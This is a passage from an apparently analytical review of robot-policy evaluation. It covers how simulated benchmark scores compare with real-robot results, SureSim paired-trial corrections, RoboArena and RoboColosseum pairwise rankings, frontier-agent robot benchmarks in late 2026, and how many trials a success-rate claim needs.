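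Chance contributes to that scatter. A success rate from 20 trials has a standard error of about 10 points, and one from 200 simulated rollouts, the benchmark's usual number, about 3. Suppose that simulation reproduced the robot's true success rates perfectly. The measured R² would still fall below 1, by an amount that depends on how widely the true rates differ:

| Standard deviation of the true rates (points) | Expected R² with a perfect simulator |
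|---|---|
| 25 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.50 |

Sampling noise could explain the whole shortfall only if the true rates were fairly close together. They are likely more spread out, since the five tasks range from lifting a cube to pulling a plate out of a rack, so at least some of the scatter probably comes from the simulator. Noise in the real scores also flattens the fitted line. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, this noise would reduce a true slope of 1 to about 0.86, the slope that Morgan and colleagues found.

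Simulated and real scores match better when each is divided by the score in the unchanged scene. Morgan and colleagues found that these ratios differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and robot, which is about as close as could be expected with 20 trials. If the true success rate is 70% with and without a change, the ratio of two 20-trial measurements has a standard error of about 21 points for one task and 9 points for the average of five tasks.

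The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that simulated scores can distinguish a mildly harmful change from a harmless one. One of the six changes was removing the instruction, which has almost no effect on ACT, so simulated and real scores could easily agree on it. Morgan and colleagues point out that they tested only one policy, so they could not check whether simulation ranks policies correctly.

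### Simulation reads too high in SO-101 Bench

The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. In October 2026, Hickok released an Isaac Lab simulation of a physical SO-101 set-up and ran five systems in both environments with identical weights. Four are VLAs fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth is a frontier agent, in which GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to locate and place objects and calls one of the VLAs, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp them. None of the five had trained on data from the physical set-up.

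The robot had to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction until it reached the next one. Each system attempted each of 45 layouts once in simulation and once on the real robot. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the real overhead camera's view.

| System | Simulation (%) | Robot (%) | Difference (points) | Same outcome (%) |
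|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84 | 64 | 20 | 76 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67 | 53 | 13 | 64 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56 | 24 | 31 | 56 |
| π0.5 | 49 | 18 | 31 | 64 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24 | 16 | 9 | 91 |

Every system scored higher in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 points. The outcomes differed in 67 of the 225 pairs of attempts. In 57 of these, the system succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, and in the other 10 the reverse happened. If only chance were involved, the 67 would split about evenly.

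One known cause is the bin, which is much lighter in reality and easier to knock out of place. Hickok considers this the main reason for the low real scores on the bin tasks. It cannot explain the whole gap, because on the tasks without a bin the five systems together still succeeded in only 32% of real attempts, compared with 49% of simulated ones.

The simulated runs also used the benchmark's standard appearance, which was part of the training data, while the physical robot stood in a room that was in none of the systems' training data. Part of the gap may therefore come from the unfamiliar room rather than from the use of simulation. A simulated test with unfamiliar backgrounds might have produced scores closer to the real ones.

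The simulated scores ranked the five systems in the same order as the real ones, with an MMRV of zero and a correlation of 0.90. A random order would match once in 120 tries on average. But the lower places were close. π0.5 had eight real successes and MolmoAct2-SO101 had seven, so another 45 trials could easily reverse them. Giving partial credit on the tasks that involve putting four objects in the bin lowers the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, which is equivalent to swapping two neighbours. The 95% confidence interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169, and a value near the upper end would mean a serious misranking.

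The agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 alone also became less certain on the real robot. In simulation, the agent solved ten layouts that Galaxea 0.5 failed and failed two that Galaxea 0.5 solved. On the real robot, the counts were ten and five, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.30). In both environments, the clock stopped while the language model was computing. The agent's real attempts took a median of 197 seconds, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5, so a user with a strict time limit might rank Galaxea 0.5 higher.

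Hickok's counts also allow a check on the effect of unfamiliar objects. These are totals for all five systems, with 75 attempts in each cell:

| Objects | Simulation (%) | Robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 75 | 48 |
| New object of a familiar kind | 60 | 37 |
| New kind of object | 33 | 20 |

New kinds of object reduced the success rate by 41 points in simulation and 28 points on the robot, but the relative drops were similar, at 55% and 58%. With 75 attempts per cell, such close agreement may be partly due to chance, though it is consistent with the result from Colosseum V2. In both benchmarks, simulation predicted the relative drop more accurately than the success rate itself.

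A larger comparison in the same paper gives a similar result, though the real and simulated tests used different weights. Hickok trained one version of GR00T N1.6, an older VLA, on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in its own environment on 906 matched combinations of task and objects. Real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across 15 groups defined by task type and object novelty. The types of failure also changed in similar ways. With familiar objects, most failures were inaccurate placements (69% on the robot and 62% in simulation), while with new kinds of object, most involved a failed grasp or the wrong object (74% and 93%).

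### Simulation reads too low for policies trained on real data

In two other studies, simulation underestimated the robot's real scores. In one, Jiang and colleagues trained ACT and π0 only on real demonstrations, then tested both on the robot and in GSWorld, their simulator with scenes rebuilt from photographs. The four tasks were placing a bottle on a box, pouring sauce, stacking cans and arranging cans on a rack. ACT averaged 50.0% on the robot and 41.0% in simulation, and π0 averaged 55.0% and 43.5%. Simulation gave the lower score in all eight combinations of policy and task.

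Each of those combinations had 10 real trials and 25 simulated ones. Completing an intermediate step, such as picking up the object, earned half credit. An average over 40 real trials has a standard error of up to 8 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence than any single difference.

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, found a result in the same direction with a different robot arm. They built a simulated copy of a workspace from a short video, mainly to generate training data, and first checked whether they could use it to compare policies. For this check, they trained Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 on 100 real demonstrations of each of two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and placing a banana and a peach on a plate.

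Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, SmolVLA on the fruit task, the two rates were equal and low. Each policy had 15 trials per task, so one trial changes the success rate by 6.7 points, and these gaps amount to only one or two trials.

The correlations in Sato and colleagues' study, 0.98 and 0.99, are weaker evidence than they appear because each is based on only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would reach a correlation of 0.98 about 6% of the time. The MMRV was zero for both tasks, but a random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six. The results are consistent with a simulator that ranks policies correctly, but they do not rule out a mediocre one.

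X Square Robot tested its simulator, X2Real, with one policy on eight tasks. The company's correlations therefore measure whether the tasks that are hard on the robot are also hard in simulation, but they cannot show that the simulator ranks policies correctly.

| Tasks | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of progress scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| All eight, including three precision tasks | 0.74 | 0.84 |

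The headline figure in the company's report, 0.84, is the correlation between simulated and real progress scores. For complete success, the correlation is 0.74, and with eight tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.95. Progress scores agree better because a policy that fails the last, delicate step in simulation still earns credit for the earlier ones. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer who cares about finished tasks. Leaving out the precision tasks raises the correlation further, but those are the tasks for which a reliable forecast would be most useful.

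### Does the training data explain the direction?

The studies differ in robots, tasks and simulators, but the direction of the error follows the source of the demonstrations:

| Study | Demonstrations used for training | Simulated minus real success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hickok | simulated | +9 to +31 |
| Jiang and colleagues, averages over four tasks | simulated | +4 to +11 |
| Jiang and colleagues, averages over four tasks | real | −9 and −12 |
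| Sato and colleagues | real | −14 to 0 |
| X Square Robot, spoon and glasses tasks | real | −20 and −70 |

The two rows from Jiang and colleagues are the most useful because both use the same robot, four tasks and simulator. Policies trained on real demonstrations did worse in simulation than on the robot, while policies trained on simulated demonstrations did worse on the robot. If the simulator had simply been easier or harder than reality, the error would have had the same sign in both rows. Some individual tasks deviate from this pattern. One policy trained on simulated data, for example, stacked cans slightly more often on the robot, but a difference that small is within the noise of ten trials.

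A policy does best in the environment where it learned, so moving it from simulation to reality, or the reverse, changes its conditions. Policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can gain a further advantage there by exploiting errors in its physics. The grasps that Foong and colleagues developed in simulation also fit this pattern, since all of them failed more often on the robot.

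The hypothesis has not had a clean test. That would require training the same network on equally many real and simulated demonstrations of the same tasks, then running both versions in both environments. Jiang and colleagues come close, but their policies also differed in the amount of data and the training method. Morgan and colleagues do not state whether the 60 demonstrations per task in Colosseum V2 were real or simulated, so their results do not help test the hypothesis.

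If the pattern holds, a simulated score can be higher or lower than the real one, depending on whether the policy was trained on simulated or real demonstrations. Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as upper bounds on real ones. That is sensible for a policy trained in the same simulator, but it would have been wrong for every policy that Jiang and colleagues trained on real demonstrations. A simulated leaderboard may also rank a policy trained on simulated demonstrations above one trained on real demonstrations, even though the second performs better on the robot. None of these studies ranked the two kinds of policy together, so their good MMRV values do not cover that case.

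### Predicting unsafe behaviour

A robot can spill a drink while successfully finishing a task. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores safety separately from success on 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has explicit rules, such as putting the lid on a container before carrying it or never toppling an object. A program checks the rules at every step using the simulator's exact positions and contacts.

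Accurately predicting a policy's success rate would not be enough to predict its safety. After fine-tuning, π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate in familiar scenes (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%. Across the four fine-tuned policies, 6% to 21% of successful rollouts included a violation.

Safety scores are also easy to misread when a policy does very little. Before fine-tuning, three policies broke no rule in 78% to 83% of rollouts, largely because they often never touched an object. In the rollouts where they did, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. The overall violation rate is the product of two quantities:

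P(violation) = P(contact) × P(violation | contact)

Fine-tuning π0.5 raised the first factor from 41% to 84% and lowered the second from 54% to 21%, so their product fell only from 22% to about 18%. A simulator would have to predict both factors. If unfamiliar images made a physical robot hesitate more often than its simulated copy, it would break fewer rules even if each contact were just as dangerous.

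Peng and colleagues also applied the rules to a physical Franka arm, in scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones. They describe the agreement between simulated and physical results as partial, and the simulation as a useful but imperfect indicator of real safety problems. A violation in simulation is a good reason to examine a policy more closely, but finding none is only weak evidence that the physical robot will be safe.

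### RoboDojo on physical robots

RoboDojo has the broadest set of physical tasks among these benchmarks, and its real scores are low. Chen and colleagues ran ten policies on the physical tasks, and the best, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 18%. Human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time, so the hardware can do the tasks and the failures come from the policies.

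Some policies rank very differently in the two parts of the benchmark. InternVLA-A1 came 17th of 30 in simulation and second of ten on the physical robots. The tasks in the two parts are not matched, so a gap like this does not necessarily mean that the simulation misranked the policy. The policy may be better at the skills that the physical tasks require.

The two ranks also come from different sets of policies. A policy ranked 17th of 30 could be second among the ten that Chen and colleagues tested physically if only one of the 16 policies above it was in that group. To measure how well simulation predicts reality, they would have to rank the same ten policies in both settings on matching tasks. Whatever caused the change in rank, the result is a warning against using a general simulated leaderboard to choose a policy for a different set of real tasks.

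### Correcting simulation with paired trials

An engineer who knows how far a simulator is off can subtract the error. SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, estimates it from paired trials, in which the policy attempts the same layout in simulation and on the robot. The corrected estimate of real success is

estimate = *S̄* + (1/*n*) Σ(*Y*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ).

Here *n* is the number of pairs. *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the real robot succeeds in pair *i* and 0 if it fails, and *S*ᵢ is coded the same way for the simulated attempt. *S̄* is the average simulated score over many rollouts.

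Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 37 times in simulation (74%) and 27 times on the robot (54%). Subtracting this 20-point gap from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 50% for the robot. The real trials alone would give 54%, but these 50 layouts appear slightly easier than usual in simulation, and the correction accounts for that.

The method does not require an accurate simulator, because a constant error in either direction cancels out on average. However, the pairs must be drawn at random from the same layouts as the large simulated set. Pairs from a tidy laboratory bench cannot correct simulated scores from cluttered kitchens, because the simulator's error may be different there.

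How much the correction improves precision depends on how often the paired outcomes disagree. Suppose the policy succeeds about half the time in both environments, and disagreements are equally common in both directions. If a share *d* of the pairs disagree, the standard error of the average difference is √(*d*/*n*). With 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulated rollouts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

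| Pairs that disagree | Real trials alone | Corrected estimate | Corrected, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

When a quarter of the pairs disagree, the simple correction does not help. The last column shows a common refinement, which multiplies the simulated scores by a weight between 0 and 1 so that an unreliable simulator counts for less. In this case, the refinement reduces the error by 13%, as much as about 16 more real trials would. When only 5% disagree, the correction halves the error, and the engineer would need about 200 real trials to reach the same precision with real trials alone.

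In most cases, the paired outcomes in SO-101 Bench differ too often for the unweighted correction to help. For Galaxea 0.5, 36% of the 45 pairs had different outcomes. The average difference would have a standard error of 8.7 points, compared with 7.4 for the real trials alone, so the correction would make the estimate worse. For MolmoAct2-SO101, only 9% of the pairs had different outcomes, and the standard error would fall from 5.4 to about 4.2 points, before adding the uncertainty of the simulated average. That policy failed most layouts in both environments, which makes matching outcomes more likely.

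Even a perfect simulator would not eliminate the disagreements. Many policies choose their movements partly at random, and small differences in an object's position can decide whether a grasp holds, so two real attempts at the same layout can end differently. Running each paired layout several times in simulation and averaging the outcomes removes the simulator's share of this randomness, but only more physical trials can reduce the robot's share.

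## Trials on real robots in unfamiliar places

Physical trials avoid a simulator's errors, but most take place on one bench in one laboratory, often the bench where operators recorded the demonstrations. To measure how policies perform in unfamiliar places, researchers have to test robots in many of them, and some places are harder than others. The same policy might succeed in 60% of attempts in a tidy office and 10% in a crowded food court, so success rates from different places are a poor way to compare two policies.

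### Comparing two hidden policies in one scene

A blinded pairwise test avoids this problem by comparing policies only within the same scene. An evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs two policies in turn without knowing which ones they are, putting everything back in place between runs. The next comparison may use another building and another task, but both policies in a pair always face the same setup. Hiding the policies' names stops evaluators from favouring the one they expect to win, for example when they judge a partly successful grasp.

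A statistical model then combines many such results into a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Suppose A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C. The model then predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten, even if the two have never been compared directly. To fit the model, software searches for the ability values that make the recorded results most likely.

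Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, applied this method to robot policies. Evaluators at seven academic institutions ran 612 comparisons of seven policies on a Franka arm mounted on a movable table, using scenes and tasks they chose. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for the task, although very hard or very easy tasks do little to distinguish better policies from worse ones. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model to account for task difficulty and for policies that are unusually good at certain kinds of task.

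To check the ranking, the researchers ran all seven policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The pairwise tests produced a ranking closer to the one from this full set than a conventional evaluation with fixed tasks at one site did. This shows that a limited number of pairs can substitute for the full set, but it does not establish that the evaluators' tasks resemble the ones a buyer would want done.

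### RoboColosseum's 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much larger test of the same kind. (The benchmark is separate from the simulated COLOSSEUM and Colosseum V2.) Over 41 days in September and October, operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, each with a different task. They worked in offices, libraries, parks, dormitories, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The robots included the low-cost SO-101 arm, a Franka arm and a two-armed robot called YAM.

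The trials tested eight systems. Five were VLAs (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2), and three were frontier agents based on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The VLAs had trained on a general dataset for each type of robot, but no system had trained on the test tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues rank the systems with a Rasch model, which uses each system's own success or failure instead of the evaluator's preference. The probability that policy *p* succeeds at task *t* is

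P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_p − β_t)),

where β is the difficulty of the task. The model estimates β from the outcomes and from the evaluator's rating of the task on a scale of 1 to 10.

Task difficulty strongly affects how well a trial can distinguish two policies. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of attempts at an easy task and policy B in 30%, so A's odds of success are 3.5 times B's. On a task where B succeeds only 1% of the time, the same odds ratio gives A a success rate of 3.4%. Both policies fail in most comparisons on that task, which is evidence that the task is hard but not of which policy is better.

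Many comparisons in RoboColosseum ended in failure. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories: picking and placing, stacking and arranging, opening and closing, reorienting objects, handling soft objects, and using tools. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category.

A ranking can show which VLA to try first without revealing such low success rates. MolmoAct2 was the strongest VLA in all six categories. Its comparison score, which is the chance of beating an average system plus half the chance of a tie, ranged from 58% to 77%, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks.

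The systems also did much worse on tasks that the evaluators rated as harder, completing 30.7% of those rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. Average progress through a task fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, and the robots usually failed the hardest tasks long before the last step. It is unclear whether these averages include the successful attempts.

Evaluators recorded these ratings along with the outcome, so watching two robots fail may have made a task seem harder. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the mix of robots and task types differs between the levels. Even so, a 30.7% success rate on the easiest group is low for tasks the evaluators had chosen as feasible.

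### Agents and VLAs in the same scenes

In 901 of the comparisons, a frontier agent and a VLA attempted the same task. The agent made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in the other 242. The agents' average advantage was 5.3 percentage points of progress, but it was very uneven:

| Agent | Progress compared with VLAs (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11.0 |
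| Grok 4.7 | −7.5 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the SO-101 and the two-armed YAM. General-purpose models not designed to control robots could therefore match or beat specialised ones in unfamiliar places, though they were still far from reliable.

The SO-101 result is the least certain. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the test sites in half at random and ranked the systems on each half. On the Franka and YAM robots, the two rankings agreed on which system was better for about 85% of pairs. On the SO-101, they agreed for 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from chance.

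The ranking also depends on the number of comparisons. After a first round, software chose the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most. With this method, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough to agree with the final ranking on about 90% of pairs, while random pairing needed about 1,000. Random subsets needed about 4,755 comparisons to reach 95% agreement, but much of that agreement comes from overlap, since a subset that large contains 83% of the data behind the final ranking.

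### After 100 demonstrations at the test site

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the five VLAs under much more familiar conditions. They chose five tasks for each of four robots (the three arms above and Unitree's G1 humanoid) and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task at the test site, with the same robot in the same surroundings. Every VLA trained on these demonstrations and then had 25 trials per task. The positions of the objects and some conditions could still vary within limits set for each task. These are the average success rates in percent:

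| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 0 |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 49.6 | 0 |
| G0.5 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 0 |

π0.5 reached 84.0% on the Franka arm and 93.6% on the two-armed robot. With YAM, it swept up with a dustpan, closed a microwave and cleared a table in every trial, and stacked cups in 72%.

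Other policies did well on some tasks and failed others completely. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88% of trials. Both had learned from the same demonstrations, so that data alone cannot explain the difference.

Policies could also fail at very different points in the same task. When closing a laptop, G0.5 began to lower the lid in all 25 trials but got it halfway down in only one. MolmoAct2 got the lid almost closed in 24 trials but fully closed it in only seven. A developer would need to find out why G0.5 stops pushing early, while MolmoAct2 needs only a slightly longer push at the end.

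Operators stopped two of the YAM tests for safety: LingBot-VLA v2 at the drawer after one trial and GR00T N1.7 at the microwave after nine. The missing trials count as failures, so these two averages may be somewhat too low.

The tests in unfamiliar places and at familiar sites used different tasks and policy weights, so the gap between their results (13% or less versus 84% or 93.6%) does not isolate the effect of distribution shift. In the unfamiliar places, evaluators made up a new task each time, and many of these tasks were very hard. At the familiar sites, the researchers chose five tasks per robot in advance. The policies in the first test had trained on a broad dataset for their robot, while those in the second started from the basic pretrained model and learned only from the 100 demonstrations of each task.

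Task difficulty alone could explain a large gap. On RoboDojo's physical tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 12.8% of trials, although operators had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task there too. The humanoid results also suggest this, since no policy completed any of its five tasks even after training at the test site. To isolate the effect of the place, an experimenter would have to train a policy to close one microwave, then test it on a microwave in another kitchen without further training.

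### Rankings that change with the robot

The best policy on one robot was often mediocre on another. Nguyen and colleagues measure this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if several rankings are identical and 0 if every policy has the same total of ranks. They ranked the five VLAs on each robot by average progress score, because success rates cannot separate them on the humanoid:

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 | Sum of ranks |
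|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

The average sum is 12. If all four rankings were the same, the sums would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and their squared distances from 12 would add up to 160. The actual squared distances add up to 38, so

W = 38 / 160 ≈ 0.24.

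These four rankings agree no better than chance, since four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. Nguyen and colleagues call this weak agreement, which overstates it. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, where all five policies failed, with progress scores between 13% and 23%. Without the humanoid, W rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings, but with only five policies that difference could be luck.

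Each robot also had its own five tasks. GR00T N1.7 may have come first on the SO-101 because it suits that arm or because it suits stacking bowls, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

The policies' ranking in unfamiliar places also poorly predicted their ranking after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two was −0.20 on the SO-101, −0.40 on the Franka arm and 0.20 on YAM. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in unfamiliar places and first after fine-tuning at the site. A developer who plans to fine-tune a policy for a single kitchen therefore has little reason to choose it by its ranking before fine-tuning.

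### Frontier agents in late 2026

RoboColosseum's agents are a generation old. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and both do much better on several robot tests.

The most direct comparison on physical robots comes from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for two-armed YAM robots, with 30 trials of each task spread over six workstations. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. With 480 trials, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, a task that various models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

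Thirty repetitions of a set task at the same six stations mainly measure how reliably an agent can do that task there. Even if the stations are new to a general-purpose model, the trials provide little evidence about how much its performance would drop in another room.

The start-up Robocurve reported a much higher score, 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra on six RoboDojo tasks. Robocurve's profile at the investor Y Combinator describes it as a developer of real-world robot benchmarks. Its result is not comparable with π0.5's score on all 18 physical tasks, because the six tasks are only a small part of RoboDojo and may be easier than the rest.

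Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published a preview of a test with physical robot arms in October 2026 and one with a simulated humanoid in November. The simulated test, described in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), varies the scene far more than Ember-0 does. Each model first gets five practice attempts at a task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting, layout and set of objects. Details of the task also change, such as the melody to play or the shelf to use.

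GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Almost half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of its 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Together, all the models tested put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

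The changed scenes may not have caused these failures. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation attempt, even though the rooms and lighting were also new. Grasping a plate or a shirt with three-fingered hands may be too hard for the models even in a familiar room. Artificial Analysis did not report a score for unchanged scenes, which is needed to measure the loss from the changes.

A different simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, did test agents with damaged images. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a news report on its October results, describes poor image quality as a weakness of all four models tested. Image noise and objects blocking the lens lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score almost four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in between. The report does not explain the scale used to measure these losses, so they show which model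 was most sensitive but not how much performance the models lost.

### Whole jobs instead of single actions

Robots' Last Exam, a simulation released on 28 November 2026, tests whether frontier agents can do complete jobs, such as making a latte or scanning groceries at a till, without step-by-step instructions. In the first round, nine models attempted 16 jobs once each in eight reconstructed workplaces. No model finished any job with a simulated two-armed robot on a mobile base, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

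The models did better when the simulator removed the robot's body and let them move two free-floating grippers and a camera directly. In this setup, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 finished two and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. Joint limits and reach must explain some of the failures. The successes were slow, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging about five hours per job.

The benchmark also has 80 separate steps, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of them but only two of the 16 whole jobs. 新浪科技 attributes the gap to small mistakes that carry over from one step to the next, such as not pressing coffee grounds firmly enough.

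Such mistakes probably hurt performance, but the gap would exist without them. The 16 jobs had 80 steps in total, an average of five each. If each step had an independent 48.75% chance of success, a five-step job would succeed less than 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 would finish about half a job out of 16 on average. It finished two, perhaps because its successful steps were concentrated in the easier jobs.

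The developers also compared their simulator with a physical two-armed robot on three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote a control program and refined it in simulation, and the program then ran unchanged on the physical robot. It succeeded in 85.6% of physical trials, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. VLAs trained on simulated demonstrations also perform worse on physical robots, although this agent learned by revising code instead of adjusting a network's weights. The developers had matched the simulated cameras, gripper and scene size to the physical set-up, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would perform in a room that nobody has measured.

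Despite these failures, progress in 2026 has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best available policy completes at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the first two places in Playground's overall ranking. The report adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

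### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a car production line

Google DeepMind's newest robot model, a VLA, has the highest success rate from a working environment. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), which announced the model on 10 November, reports 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), the trial took place in factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

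The factory was a real workplace, but it was more familiar to the policy than a stranger's kitchen would be, because the robot's maker, Apptronik, had prepared for the job. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had markedly improved performance, and that performance fell only slightly on the move to the real line. That small drop is the trial's most relevant result for distribution shift, but neither company has quantified it.

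The 96% success rate in the factory also does not carry over to other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in the laboratory the model scored 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks.

Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials the 96% is based on, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. The number of trials makes a large difference:

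| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 24 successes in 25 trials | 80% to 99% |
| 96 in 100 | 90% to 98% |
| 480 in 500 | 94% to 97% |

### How many trials a claim needs

A perfect record in a few trials is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a robot succeeds in all of 10 trials. A policy with a true success rate of 69% would do this about 2.5% of the time, since 0.69^10 ≈ 0.025. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is about 69%. For *n* successes in *n* trials, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*):

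| Trials, all successful | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 25 | 86% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 300 | 99% |

Nguyen and colleagues report π0.5's three perfect results on YAM as 100% with a standard error of zero. With 25 trials of each task, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, even though the reported figures imply that the policy can never fail. Similarly, a model that finishes none of the 16 jobs in Robots' Last Exam could still have a true success rate of up to 21%. But for five humanoid tasks with 25 failures each, the average true success rate could be at most about 3%.

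Showing that a robot rarely fails takes many more trials. To conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of completing that many (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The calculation is one-sided because only a high failure rate matters here. A single failure raises the requirement to about 475 trials. At ten minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, 300 trials take 50 hours for each task and each version of the policy.

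A success rate that looks high in a test can be too low for steady work. At 96%, a robot completes 25 tasks in a row only 36% of the time (0.96^25 ≈ 0.36). To complete all 25 tasks 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.8%. If the factory robot picked one bracket a minute and failed on 4% of them, someone would have to correct about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a mistake. A robot that detects that its hand is empty and tries again delays the line by a few seconds, but a wrong bracket in the container could stop the line.

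All these figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Three hundred successes with one mug on one bench put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate only for that setup. Adding more trials in that setup would not show how often the robot fails with glass tumblers in a dark kitchen.

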